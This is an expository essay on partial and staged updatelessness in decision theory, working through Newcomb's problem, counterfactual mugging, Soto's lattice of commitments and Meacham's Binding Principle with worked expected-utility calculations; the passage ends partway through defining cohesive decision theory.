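# Partial and Staged Updatelessness in Decision Theory

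## Updating, not updating, and the cases that divide them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. The textbook method is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it would be, weights these numbers by the outcomes' probabilities, and takes the option with the highest total. The method does not specify which probabilities to use. On the usual view, the agent should use its current ones, which take into account everything it has learned. On a less common view, updatelessness, the agent should follow the plan that looked best before its evidence came in, whatever it has learned since.

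Partial and staged updatelessness fall between updating fully and not updating at all. A partially updateless agent judges its plans using some facts and ignoring others, while a staged one ignores a fact for a time and then takes it into account. Interest in these positions comes from a few puzzle cases, most of which involve someone who predicts what the agent will do and rewards it accordingly. The two extremes give opposite answers in several of these cases, and each gives at least one answer that many people find hard to accept.

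A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might find itself in ("if it is raining, take the umbrella; if not, leave it"). The *prior* is the set of probabilities, held before taking in the evidence in question, that an agent uses to judge policies. An *updating agent* picks the act with the highest expected utility given everything it has learned. An *updateless agent* follows the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior, regardless of what it has learned since.

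### The two rules

Write e for everything the agent has learned, a for an act open to it, o for an outcome and U(o) for that outcome's utility. An updating agent picks the act a that maximises

EU(a | e) = Σ P(o | e, a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes. Two theories disagree about how to read the probability inside it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as an ordinary conditional probability: how likely is o, given the evidence and the further news that the agent does a? Causal decision theory (CDT) puts P(o | e, do(a)) in its place, where do(a) stands for reaching into the situation and setting the act to a. Everything the act causes changes with it, and everything else stays as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, define both theories in roughly this way. So EDT values an act by what it is evidence for, and CDT by what it would cause. The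 readings come apart only where something correlates with the act although the act does not cause it. The stock example against EDT is a lesion that causes cancer and also gives people a taste for smoking, in a world where smoking itself does no harm. A CDT agent smokes, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. An EDT agent, on the usual telling, abstains, because smoking would be bad news about its health.

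The updateless rule has no e in its sum. Write π for a policy and π(e) for the act that π assigns to e. The agent finds the π that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o),

where P is now the prior, and on learning e it does π(e). Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, arrived at the idea by asking how one should write the decision algorithm of an AI. His first version waits for an input and then looks for the best output to that input, without ever striking out the possibilities that the input rules out. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a version that matches the formula above: the algorithm computes the value of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input, and afterwards only has to look up the right entry. The thought behind it is older. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante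 optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, cite work by David Gauthier from 1989 for the practice of asking what an agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point.

An updateless agent can still learn, since its policy can make its acts depend on its evidence in any way. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red balls and five white. The agent watches the balls come out one at a time and, before each draw, states a probability that the next one is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Under the policy with the best average score, the agent states the share of red among the remaining balls, exactly as an ordinary Bayesian would: 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red, and 3/8 after two.

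There is a general reason for the agreement. Suppose that the agent's policy has no bearing on which evidence turns up, and that the payoff after each piece of evidence depends only on what the agent does there. Then the value of a policy by the prior splits into separate terms,

EU(π) = Σ P(e) · EU(π(e) | e),

one for each piece of evidence the agent might receive. Each term contains a single entry of the policy, so the agent can fill in the entries one by one, and the best entry for e is simply the act that an updating agent would choose on learning e. As long as both agents read the probabilities in the same way, then, they can disagree only where one of the two suppositions fails. That happens when branches are *linked*. A branch is one way things could have gone, such as the coin landing heads, and two branches are linked when the payoff in one depends on what the agent does, or would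 do, in the other. Predictors are the usual source of such links.

P(o | π) can also be read either causally or evidentially. A CDT agent counts the prediction among its policy's effects only if it settles the policy before the predictor examines the agent. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth. At any later time, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by planning to please this predictor. They therefore use the evidential reading to judge policies, and the updateless verdicts on the following cases are based on it too.

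### Four standard cases

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Let p be its probability that the million is there. Nothing it does now can alter p, so one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more. An EDT agent takes one box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent would still take one box with a much less accurate predictor. At 75% accuracy, Cooper and colleagues calculate $750,000 for one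 box and $251,000 for both, and the break-even point is an accuracy of 50.05%.

The updateless agent also takes one box, by the same sums. No evidence about the contents has come in, so there is nothing for it to disregard. Newcomb's problem by itself tests how an agent reads its probabilities and does not touch the question of updating. (Even the CDT verdict rests on an assumption. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, then an agent standing before the boxes might be the simulation, and its choice might be what fills the box. Cooper and colleagues show that at even odds taking one box then comes out ahead by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on purely causal grounds. The usual verdict is for an agent that is sure it is the real one.)

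Updating starts to matter once both boxes are transparent. In this version, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor fills the million-dollar box only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent sees the million. It then knows that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents alike take both boxes. The EDT agent no longer takes just one because it already knows the million is there, so leaving the $1,000 behind would give it no further evidence of that.

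The ranking reverses when policies are evaluated by the prior. A policy specifies what to do if the box is full and what to do if it is empty. If the predictor never errs, every policy that takes one box on seeing it full is worth $1,000,000, whatever it does with an empty box, because an agent with such a policy never sees one. A policy that takes both boxes on seeing the million is worth $1,000 if it also takes both when the million is missing, and nothing if it then takes only the empty box. So the updateless agent leaves the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, regards that as irrational, since taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and that most of those who take both leave with $1,000. The dispute is over whether these results show that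 taking one box was rational, and more detail about the boxes will not settle it.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure but feels quite different. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who reads people extremely well offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $100 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal, and she drives on alone if she foresees that the agent will not pay. Once in the city, the agent can only lose by paying (−$100 against $0), so CDT and EDT agents refuse. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, then by the prior paying is worth −$100 and refusing −$1,000,000, so the updateless agent pays and survives. If the driver misjudges one passenger in a hundred, paying is still far better, at −$10,099 against −$990,000 for refusing.

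In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the hitchhiker case, the driver asks for $1,000. They argue that paying her is precisely equivalent to leaving $1,000 behind when the other box is visibly full, and they find it suspicious that some philosophers would do one but not the other. They suggest that the money may be vivid in one story and death in the other, or that the hitchhiker's debt to a rescuer may bring morality into a question about self-interest. The second suggestion seems right, if incomplete, and it is a reason not to rely on the hitchhiker case alone when arguing for updatelessness.

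In both of these cases, the agent that makes the sacrifice has already received the benefit, either the million in front of it or its safe arrival in the city, and very probably would not have received it under a different policy. In counterfactual mugging, the agent asked to make the sacrifice has received no benefit. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a visit from Omega, the usual name for a reliable predictor of people that never lies. Omega has tossed a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the $100.

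Judged from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth $0. After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0. The updateless agent pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse, although, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, both would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never return, so the agent cannot be investing in its reputation. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract binding it to pay. Nesov also stipulates that, on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, the coin lands tails in nearly all the worlds, so few other versions of the agent collect the $10,000. The agent must therefore weigh a certain loss in the actual branch against a gain in a branch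 that did not happen. People's answers still depend on how the problem is described. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most people say yes when Omega is a regular part of the environment who often asks such questions. A habit of paying makes money over many fresh tosses, so paying is harder to defend when there is only one.

The $4,950 figure also depends on what the prior includes. One reader of Nesov's post proposed a second being, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If the agent expects to meet this being with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so the policy of paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Other readers replied that Omega is the one who actually appeared, but an agent that reasons this way has updated on part of its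 evidence. Nesov's own calculation does the same, since it takes Omega and the terms of the game as given and leaves out only the result of the coin toss. The agent never had exactly that knowledge, because Nesov stipulates that it learned of the game and the result together.

The table lists the verdicts, assuming the predictors never err. In the last two columns, the first figure is for taking one box or paying, and the second is for taking both boxes or refusing.

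| Case | Updating agent, CDT | Updating agent, EDT | Updateless agent | Value by the prior | Value once the evidence is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both | takes one | takes one | $1,000,000 against $1,000 | no evidence about the box |
| Transparent Newcomb, million visible | takes both | takes both | takes one | $1,000,000 against $1,000 | $1,000,000 against $1,001,000 |
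| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | refuses | refuses | pays | −$100 against −$1,000,000 | −$100 against $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuses | refuses | pays | $4,950 against $0 | −$100 against $0 |

### A complaint against each extreme

Critics object that updating agents forgo gains they would have wanted to secure. If CDT and EDT agents knew about the transparent boxes in advance, both would irrevocably commit to taking only one. Without advance notice or a way to commit, they take both and find $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes, because it does better if it cannot see what is in them. This conflicts with the standard economic principle that a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off. Under their own proposal, functional decision theory, an agent chooses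 as if it were setting the output of its whole decision procedure, including in predictors' models of it. They claim that such an agent needs neither a blindfold nor a prior commitment.

Defenders of updating answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that one can invent a predictor to reward any folly. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the objection with "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, which would do very well if a predictor paid its followers and punished everyone else. Their reply is that Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides. Anyone can collect the million by being predictably disposed to take one box. This reply is effective against the charge that the game is rigged, but less effective against someone who accepts that the disposition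 is good to have and still denies that acting on it is rational once the million is in the box. Some causal decision theorists hold this view. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as philosophers who accept that a rational agent's earlier and later choices may conflict.

Updateless agents face the opposite objection, that they keep making sacrifices for possibilities they know did not happen. After tails, the agent in Nesov's story knows that paying $100 will gain it nothing. It pays anyway because it still gives heads the probability it had before the toss, which it would no longer do for any other purpose. The rule also sets no limit on the loss. With a fair coin, it recommends paying whenever the gain on heads would have exceeded the loss on tails, however terrible that loss is. Readers of Nesov's post noticed this immediately. One of them had Omega announce that it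 would have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence had the coin fallen the other way, and that it now wants the agent to murder fifteen people. Some replies said yes, though it is hard to tell how seriously. Small losses can also add up, because if Omega keeps making new offers based on the same toss, the updateless agent pays each time, even long after learning the result.

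## Updating on some facts and not others

A *partially updateless* agent judges policies by probabilities that it has updated on only some of its evidence. The evidence it updates on is its *kept information*, or K. In Nesov's calculation for counterfactual mugging, K is everything the agent knows except the result of the coin toss.

### The general rule

K is a part of e, everything the agent has learned, in the sense that anyone who knows e also knows K. The agent finds the policy π that maximises

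EU(π | K) = Σ P(o | K, π) · U(o),

and then does π(e). With an empty K, this is the updateless rule. With K equal to e, the agent sets aside every branch in which it would have learned something else. Normally only the policy's entry for e still matters then, and the best act to put there is the one an updating agent would choose. The word "normally" allows for cases where the payoff in the actual branch also depends on what the agent would do elsewhere. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, remark that it is hard to come up with a sensible problem in which the difference shows.

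They also point out that an updateless agent has to stop conditioning on what it sees, as well as choose among policies instead of acts. In the transparent-box problem, an agent that conditions on seeing the million takes both boxes, whether it compares acts or whole policies. If it doesn't condition on what it sees, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the policy "one box if the million is there, both if it is missing" has an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for "always both".

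The choice of K is separate from the choice between CDT and EDT, since one can read the probability in the formula causally or evidentially for any K. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its exact copy each decide whether to cooperate. They both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. EDT agents cooperate and CDT agents defect. In MacDermott and colleagues' comparison, making either kind of agent updateless changes nothing here, because neither twin observes anything before choosing.

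The agent can still use a fact that is left out of K. K fixes the weights by which the agent compares policies, and once it has picked a policy, it uses all of e to look up its act. Ordinary planning works the same way. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) computes the expected value of a policy from the probabilities at the start. A delivery robot with such a policy chooses it before setting off, and still stops when it sees a wall.

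People sometimes use "updating" more broadly. Martín Soto, a researcher who has written several posts on updatelessness, counts an agent as updating on a piece of information if different information would have changed some of its acts. By that standard, anyone who takes an umbrella because it is raining has updated on the rain, and an agent that updated on nothing would do the same thing whatever happened. The updateless agent that watched the urn did update in this sense, since it stated a new probability before each draw.

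### Soto's lattice

Suppose Omega plays two counterfactual muggings with the same agent, one with a gold coin and one with a silver coin, both fair. The gold game has Nesov's stakes, $100 against $10,000, while in the silver game the prize is only $300. Both coins have landed tails. The agent could leave out both results, or keep both, or leave out one and keep the other. (Leaving out a result here includes leaving out Omega's request, which gives the result away.)

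In a February 2024 post on the lattice of partial updatelessness, Soto maps choices of this kind. Let S be the set of facts the agent might learn and update on. A commitment is a subset of S containing the facts the agent promises not to update on. The empty subset is no commitment, and S itself is complete updatelessness. One commitment is more updateless than another if it contains every fact in the other and at least one more.

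For three facts, say the gold result, the silver result and whether it is raining in Lisbon, there are eight commitments, which correspond to the corners of a cube balanced on one corner. The agent leaves out no facts at the bottom corner, one at each of the three corners above it, two at each of the next three, and all three at the top. Each edge leads up to a commitment where the agent leaves out one more fact.

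Going up the edges ranks 19 of the 28 pairs of commitments. The other nine pairs cannot be ranked. For example, an agent that leaves out only the gold result cannot be ranked against one that leaves out only the silver result, because each updates on a fact that the other ignores. Counting the ignored facts does not help, since an agent that leaves out both the silver result and the weather still cannot be ranked against one that leaves out only the gold result. So an agent's degree of updatelessness often cannot be expressed as a number.

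The two games give each corner a dollar value, judged from before the tosses. Leaving both results out of the update is worth $4,950 + $100 = $5,050. Leaving out only the gold result is worth $4,950, leaving out only the silver result is worth $100, and updating on both is worth nothing. Also leaving out the weather in Lisbon doesn't change any of these values.

Three facts are easy to list, but a real agent could learn any of infinitely many. It can still state some commitments by listing facts, such as "I will not update on these ten facts" or "I will update on these ten and nothing else". Other commitments leave out infinitely many facts and keep infinitely many, so the agent can't list either set and needs a rule that determines whether to update on any given fact. Soto takes the rule to be a computer program. Every program is a finite text, so one could in principle number all the programs,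 which is impossible for the subsets of an infinite set. Most corners of the infinite lattice therefore don't correspond to any commitment an agent could make.

The program could be as simple as a rule that rejects every sentence containing a particular word, or as complex as a copy of the agent's whole reasoning that studies each fact and decides whether to let it through. A simple rule is easy to predict but will sort many facts badly. The copy will sort them better, but it has to examine a fact to judge it, and examining some facts may do the damage even if the copy then withholds them.

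Committing to a program also lets the agent cope with not knowing what S contains. Some facts involve possibilities the agent has never considered, which is a difficulty for the prior as well as for K. The agent can choose a program for its general features, as people agree to arbitration without knowing what disputes will come up. But it should not commit while it knows almost nothing about the program, and Soto finds this requirement circular. The agent has to learn what a program would do with a given fact, so if it studies the candidates before choosing one, it is already updating. In his account, the agent decides at each step whether to think further or commit. He doubts that refining the formalism would help much in deciding which commitment to make.

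In *UDT1.01*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer Diffractor (2024) finds a similar limit on what an agent can plan for. Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent can write down beforehand how it will respond, and unplanned if it cannot or did not. To choose a policy, the agent has to work out how well the candidates would do, and it responds to the results without having planned its response. It could try to plan for those results too, but the number of possible plans soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no observations can come out in 1,024 ways. If the agent has two possible acts in each case, it has 2 to the power of 1,024 policies to compare, a number with 309 digits. Any agent that must think before choosing a policy therefore adds something to K by thinking, regardless of what it meant to leave out.

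### When the choice of K matters

Usually the agent need not worry about K, because every choice of K leads to the same act. As long as no branches are linked, the split of expected utility from the updateless rule carries over:

EU(π | K) = Σ P(e | K) · EU(π(e) | e).

K appears only in the weights P(e | K). Each weight multiplies the value of every act the agent could take on learning e, so it cannot change which act is best. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1 and getting wet has a utility of −10. An agent that doesn't update on the rain, and gives it a prior probability of 0.3, compares −0.3 with −3 for the entry "if it rains". An agent that updates on the rain compares −1 with −10, so both agents take the umbrella.

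*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) uses the same term-by-term reasoning to give an argument, due to Brown, that no other plan has a higher expected utility than the updating agent's. The argument is a sound defence of ordinary updating, but it requires a separate term for each piece of evidence, and the terms are no longer separate when there are predictors.

When branches are linked, a single entry in the policy affects several terms, and then the weights count. In the gold game, the entry "pay on tails" brings in $10,000 on heads and costs $100 on tails, so its value is

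P(heads | K) · $10,000 − P(tails | K) · $100.

This is positive as long as the probability of heads given K is above 1/101 (just under 1%). Any other fact the agent keeps or leaves out matters only if it changes that probability.

A comparison with the updateless agent makes clear what keeping K gives up. By the prior, the value of a policy is

EU(π) = P(K | π) · EU(π | K) + P(not K | π) · EU(π | not K).

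An agent that keeps K judges policies only by EU(π | K), so it ignores what its policy does in branches where K is false and any influence its policy has on whether K is true. With the transparent boxes, only the influence matters. The policy of taking one box on seeing the million makes it 99% likely that the million is there, and the policy of taking both makes it 1% likely, but an agent that keeps the fact that it sees the million ignores this difference. In the gold game, the policy has no influence on the coin, but an agent that keeps "tails" ignores the prize on heads.

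Updating on K is harmless, judged by the prior, when the branches where K is true are not linked to those where it is false. Any influence on K itself counts as a link. The partially updateless agent still takes account of links between the branches that K leaves open. The weather in Lisbon never mattered because it does not separate linked branches. To find facts that could be harmful to update on, the agent needs to examine only those that do.

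A partially updateless agent can do worse than both a fully updating agent and a fully updateless one. Suppose Omega draws one of three cards, red, blue or green, with equal probability. On red, it asks the agent for $100. On blue, it pays the agent $200 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on red. On green, it takes $1,000 from the agent if it makes the same prediction. The card is red. An updating agent refuses because paying would only lose it $100. An updateless agent also refuses, because under the prior a policy of paying has an expected value of ($200 − $100 − $1,000) / 3 = −$300. An agent that updates only on the fact that the card is not green gives red and blue a probability of one half each, values paying at 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50, and pays. Its policy loses $300 on average under the prior, while the other two agents break even.

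This K lets the agent trade between red and blue while the loss falls on green. Leaving out one more fact made the agent more updateless by the lattice's ordering but moved it further from the updateless verdict. An agent that wants a partial scheme for the sake of its results therefore has to check where the links are, rather than leaving out as many facts as it finds comfortable.

### Facts that give other facts away

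Facts are rarely independent enough for the agent to choose separately whether to update on each one, as it has so far. Let p be "the gold coin landed tails" and q be "the silver coin landed tails", and suppose that the gold coin landed tails and the silver coin heads. The agent has resolved not to update on p, but it does update on the facts that q is false and that exactly one of p and q is true. Together these imply p, so the agent gives p a probability of 1, values paying in the gold game at −$100, and refuses. It never updated on p directly, but it makes the same decision as if it had.

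Checking the kept facts one by one would not have caught this. With two fair coins, learning only q leaves the probability of p at one half, and so does learning only that exactly one of p and q is true, but learning both facts settles p. Since any two of the three facts settle the third, an agent that tries to leave out just one still has all three. Soto's eight commitments therefore reduce to five distinct ones: keep all three facts, keep only one (three ways), or keep none.

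Soto recognizes this difficulty and considers requiring that no collection of facts in S reveal any other fact in S. He is not sure that this is possible in realistic situations, and he expects that facts chosen to satisfy it would look strange and complicated. It may be better to replace the list of facts by dividing the agent's possible situations into groups, with each situation in exactly one group, and letting K be the information about which group the agent's situation is in. This gives the updating agent when each situation has its own group and the updateless agent when all situations share one.

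This satisfies two requirements that a list can violate. One is that K must contain everything that follows from its contents. Otherwise the agent's probabilities contradict each other. For example, the agent might know that q is false and that exactly one of p and q is true, but still give p a probability of one half.

The other requirement is that the agent must keep the same information in every situation that K leaves open. An agent that ignores only bad news violates this requirement. Suppose that, whichever way a coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent ignores the result if it is tails but uses it if it is heads. On tails, it calculates that always paying is worth $9,900, so it pays. On heads, it knows the result, sees nothing to gain by paying, and refuses. Omega predicts the refusal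 and so pays nothing on tails. The agent averages $4,950, half of what it expected on tails, because it evaluated a policy of always paying but refuses on heads.

Grouping situations also covers kinds of kept information that a list of ignored facts would miss. Two coins can land in four ways, and there are fifteen ways to sort those four outcomes into groups. Leaving out some of p, q and "exactly one of p and q" yields only five of these groupings. The other ten include the grouping for an agent that keeps only whether both coins landed tails.

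Even a K that meets both requirements may not produce the behavior the agent wanted. In the original story, Omega asks for the $100 only on tails, so an agent that leaves out the coin but keeps "Omega is asking me for $100" can still infer the result. Evidence about the result can also build up gradually. Suppose that two witnesses watched the gold coin, that each is right 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The agent leaves out the result and the request but keeps what the witnesses tell it. After one of them reports tails, the probability of heads is 5% and paying is still worth $500 − $95 = $405. After both have reported tails, the probability of heads is 1/362 and paying is worth about −$72, so the agent refuses, though it never updated on the coin itself. Such an agent is not inconsistent, but anyone who wants to preserve the willingness to pay has to leave out everything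 that correlates strongly enough with tails, which may be a great deal in a world where coins leave traces.

Mathematics makes the first requirement much harder to meet. Soto describes a counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin toss with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent that has not worked out the digit may give each answer a probability of one half, and then has the same reason to pay as before. But the digit follows from elementary arithmetic, so if K must contain everything that follows from its contents, the agent cannot keep arithmetic and leave out the digit. Ordinary probability theory also rules out a probability of one half, since it assigns every mathematical truth a probability of 1. The agent needs probabilities that allow for conclusions it has not yet drawn, and a K that contains only the conclusions it has drawn. The contents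 of K then depend partly on how long the agent has spent thinking.

### Three ways of fixing K

The formula doesn't specify K, and the requirements so far rule out only some choices. Proposals for choosing K differ in what K can depend on. In the example of the gold and silver coins, both of which landed tails, suppose the agent learned the gold result on Monday and the silver result on Wednesday. When Omega made its predictions, it had seen the silver coin but not the gold one.

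An agent can fix K by subject matter. It might exclude the results of coin tosses, and anything that reveals them, and keep everything else. It then pays in both games. A more serious division is between facts about the world and facts about one's own place in it. Subject matter is the natural choice for someone who thinks certain kinds of information should be treated differently, but it is also where leaks are most likely, because facts about one subject are often evidence about another.

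K can also be whatever the agent knew at a chosen time. If that time is Tuesday, K includes the gold result but not the silver one, so the agent refuses in the gold game and pays in the silver game. Such a K automatically meets both requirements, at least if the agent draws the conclusions that follow from what it knows. Every situation that could have developed from what the agent knew on Tuesday has the same K. The choice of time still needs to be justified, and here choosing Tuesday over Sunday makes the agent give up a policy worth $4,950.

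Finally, K can depend on what someone else knew. If the agent keeps what Omega knew when it made its predictions, it keeps the silver result and leaves out the gold one. It then pays in the gold game and refuses in the silver game, the reverse of what the agent that judges from Tuesday does. To apply this rule, the agent has to know what Omega knew, and it cannot keep a fact it has never learned, even if Omega relied on it.

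Time and the predictor's knowledge are easy to confuse because, in the usual examples, the predictor acts early and knows about as much as the agent does at that point. For a CDT agent, timing also matters for another reason, which Cooper and colleagues illustrate with their DNA-reading predictor. If Omega had already examined the agent by Tuesday, a CDT agent that judges from Tuesday's standpoint refuses to pay even in the silver game, although it ignores the result of that coin.

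## Acting as one would earlier have bound oneself

If K is whatever the agent knew at a chosen time, the earliest possible time is the start, before the agent has learned anything. The philosopher Christopher Meacham developed a decision theory that judges policies from that point. He came to it through a dispute about *binding*, an act that irrevocably fixes one's later choices, and about agents who get into trouble only because they cannot bind themselves.

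The study of dynamic choice covers problems like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well.

### Satan's Apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an extreme example. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing in a finite time. Eve will be expelled from the Garden of Eden if and only if she takes infinitely many pieces. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) adds utilities. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Expulsion lowers her utility by 10.

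Suppose Eve is sure that what she does with one piece has no bearing on what she does with the others. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, she loses the Garden anyway, and taking piece n gains her 1/2^n. If she is going to take only finitely many others, she keeps the Garden whether or not she takes piece n, and taking it again gains her 1/2^n. So she takes every piece and, as she could have foreseen from the start, ends up with a whole apple and no Garden, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have left her at 0.

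If Eve can bind herself at the outset, she can commit to taking only the first n pieces, which is worth 1 − 1/2^n. No n is best, because n + 1 is always better, so Meacham lets an agent in this position settle for anything within a tiny margin of the upper limit. Twenty pieces come within a millionth of it. The commitment must be perfectly firm, however. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that if Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, then with probability 1 she gives in infinitely often.

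A plan to stop after twenty pieces doesn't help Eve if she can revise it, because she would still gain by taking the twenty-first. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore accept that an Eve who cannot bind herself, and whose choices don't influence one another, is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about Eve. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he serves her best by recommending that she take piece 37. The others reason in the same way, and Eve loses the Garden although no adviser has made a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues refuse to add a norm that would condemn the whole sequence while approving each choice in it, since a decision-maker only ever faces individual choices. They attribute Eve's loss to her inability to bind herself,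 which they do not consider a failure of rationality.

If they are right, money-pump arguments are also in doubt. Philosophers often use these arguments to try to show that a set of preferences is irrational because someone could exploit a person who has them. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that Eve can be exploited in the same way, though her preferences have no obvious defect. The paper concludes that money-pump arguments are invalid if neither binding nor anything else solves her problem.

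### The Binding Principle

Meacham draws a general claim from this defence, and its proponents confirmed to him that they hold it. According to this Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Elga pointed out that the principle needs a restriction. Consider the rule "maximise expected utility if you can bind yourself, and minimise it if you can't". It gives absurd advice only to agents who cannot bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it on that ground. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences (degrees of belief), current utilities and available acts.

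"Binding" could mean giving an agent extra options or extra willpower. An agent with extra options can, at any point, pick a whole course of action and go straight to the outcome it would have led to. An agent with extra willpower always carries out what it plans. Meacham argues that the defence needs the extra options, because willpower doesn't help a standard agent. If the agent's plan agrees with decision theory at every step, it would have reached the same outcome without willpower. If the plan departs from decision theory at some step, an agent who carries it out has stopped following the theory. If Eve uses willpower to stop at twenty pieces, she breaks the rule at piece twenty-one. If she has the extra options, she makes a single choice, which the rule permits, and then has nothing left to decide. Schwarz writes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent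 who binds itself turns its future self into "an automaton".

The principle would excuse many choices besides those in Satan's Apple. Meacham discusses Arntzenius's case of an agent who bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it.

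Based only on the teams' chances of winning, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. A CDT agent ignores the announcement because it has no effect on the game, and expects to gain $7 over the series. An EDT agent who hears that it will win compares $2 for the Red Sox with $1 for the Yankees. If it hears that it will lose, it compares −$1 with −$2. It bets on the Red Sox in both cases and expects to lose $7 over the series. If it could have bound itself before the announcements, it would have bound itself to bet on the Yankees, so by the Binding Principle its losses don't count against EDT. The same reasoning doesn't always excuse CDT's losses. If Newcomb's predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, a CDT agent still takes both boxes and gets $1,000, however good it is at binding itself.

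Meacham thinks the principle is false. He reasons that an agent who gains the power to bind itself faces a different decision problem, because it has new acts available. He adds that a bad result in one problem counts against a rule, whatever the rule recommends in another. Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself, but she would then have been in a different situation from the one she actually faces.

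To support this he compares binding with tossing a coin. In a case called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will wait for him there. If the man follows CDT, he can't settle on either city, because as soon as he leans towards one, the other looks safer. Some defenders of CDT reply that the instability goes away if he can perform a mixed act, letting a chance event pick the city. One could turn this into a Mixed Acts Principle, on which a theory can't be faulted for trouble that arises only without mixed acts. But the coin helps only if Death cannot predict how it lands, and then the man's chance of surviving rises from almost nothing to one half. This is a different and much better predicament, and we can't judge the advice he got in the old one by his prospects in the new one. Meacham holds that the same goes for Eve and binding.

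Schwarz accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need a capacity to randomise, and he is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that they also need a capacity to bind themselves. That is a reasonable view of ideal agents, but it gives little guidance to the rest of us, who can randomise or bind ourselves only unreliably, if at all.

A defender of the principle could appeal to the idea that ought implies can. If no decision rule can avoid a bad result without binding, then no particular rule is at fault for failing to avoid it. Meacham finds this plausible. But it excuses standard decision theory only if every rule leads an unbound Eve to disaster, and he constructs one that doesn't. This defeats the excuse, but it doesn't show that Eve would be right to refuse a piece that, as far as she can tell, can only do her good. Showing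 that would also require showing that the new rule is a good one.

### Cohesive decision theory

The rule tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the start, had it been able to. Write ic for the agent's initial credences, iu for its initial utilities, and w for a complete way the world could be. The *cohesive expected utility* of a policy π is

CoEU(π) = Σ ic(w : π) · iu(w),

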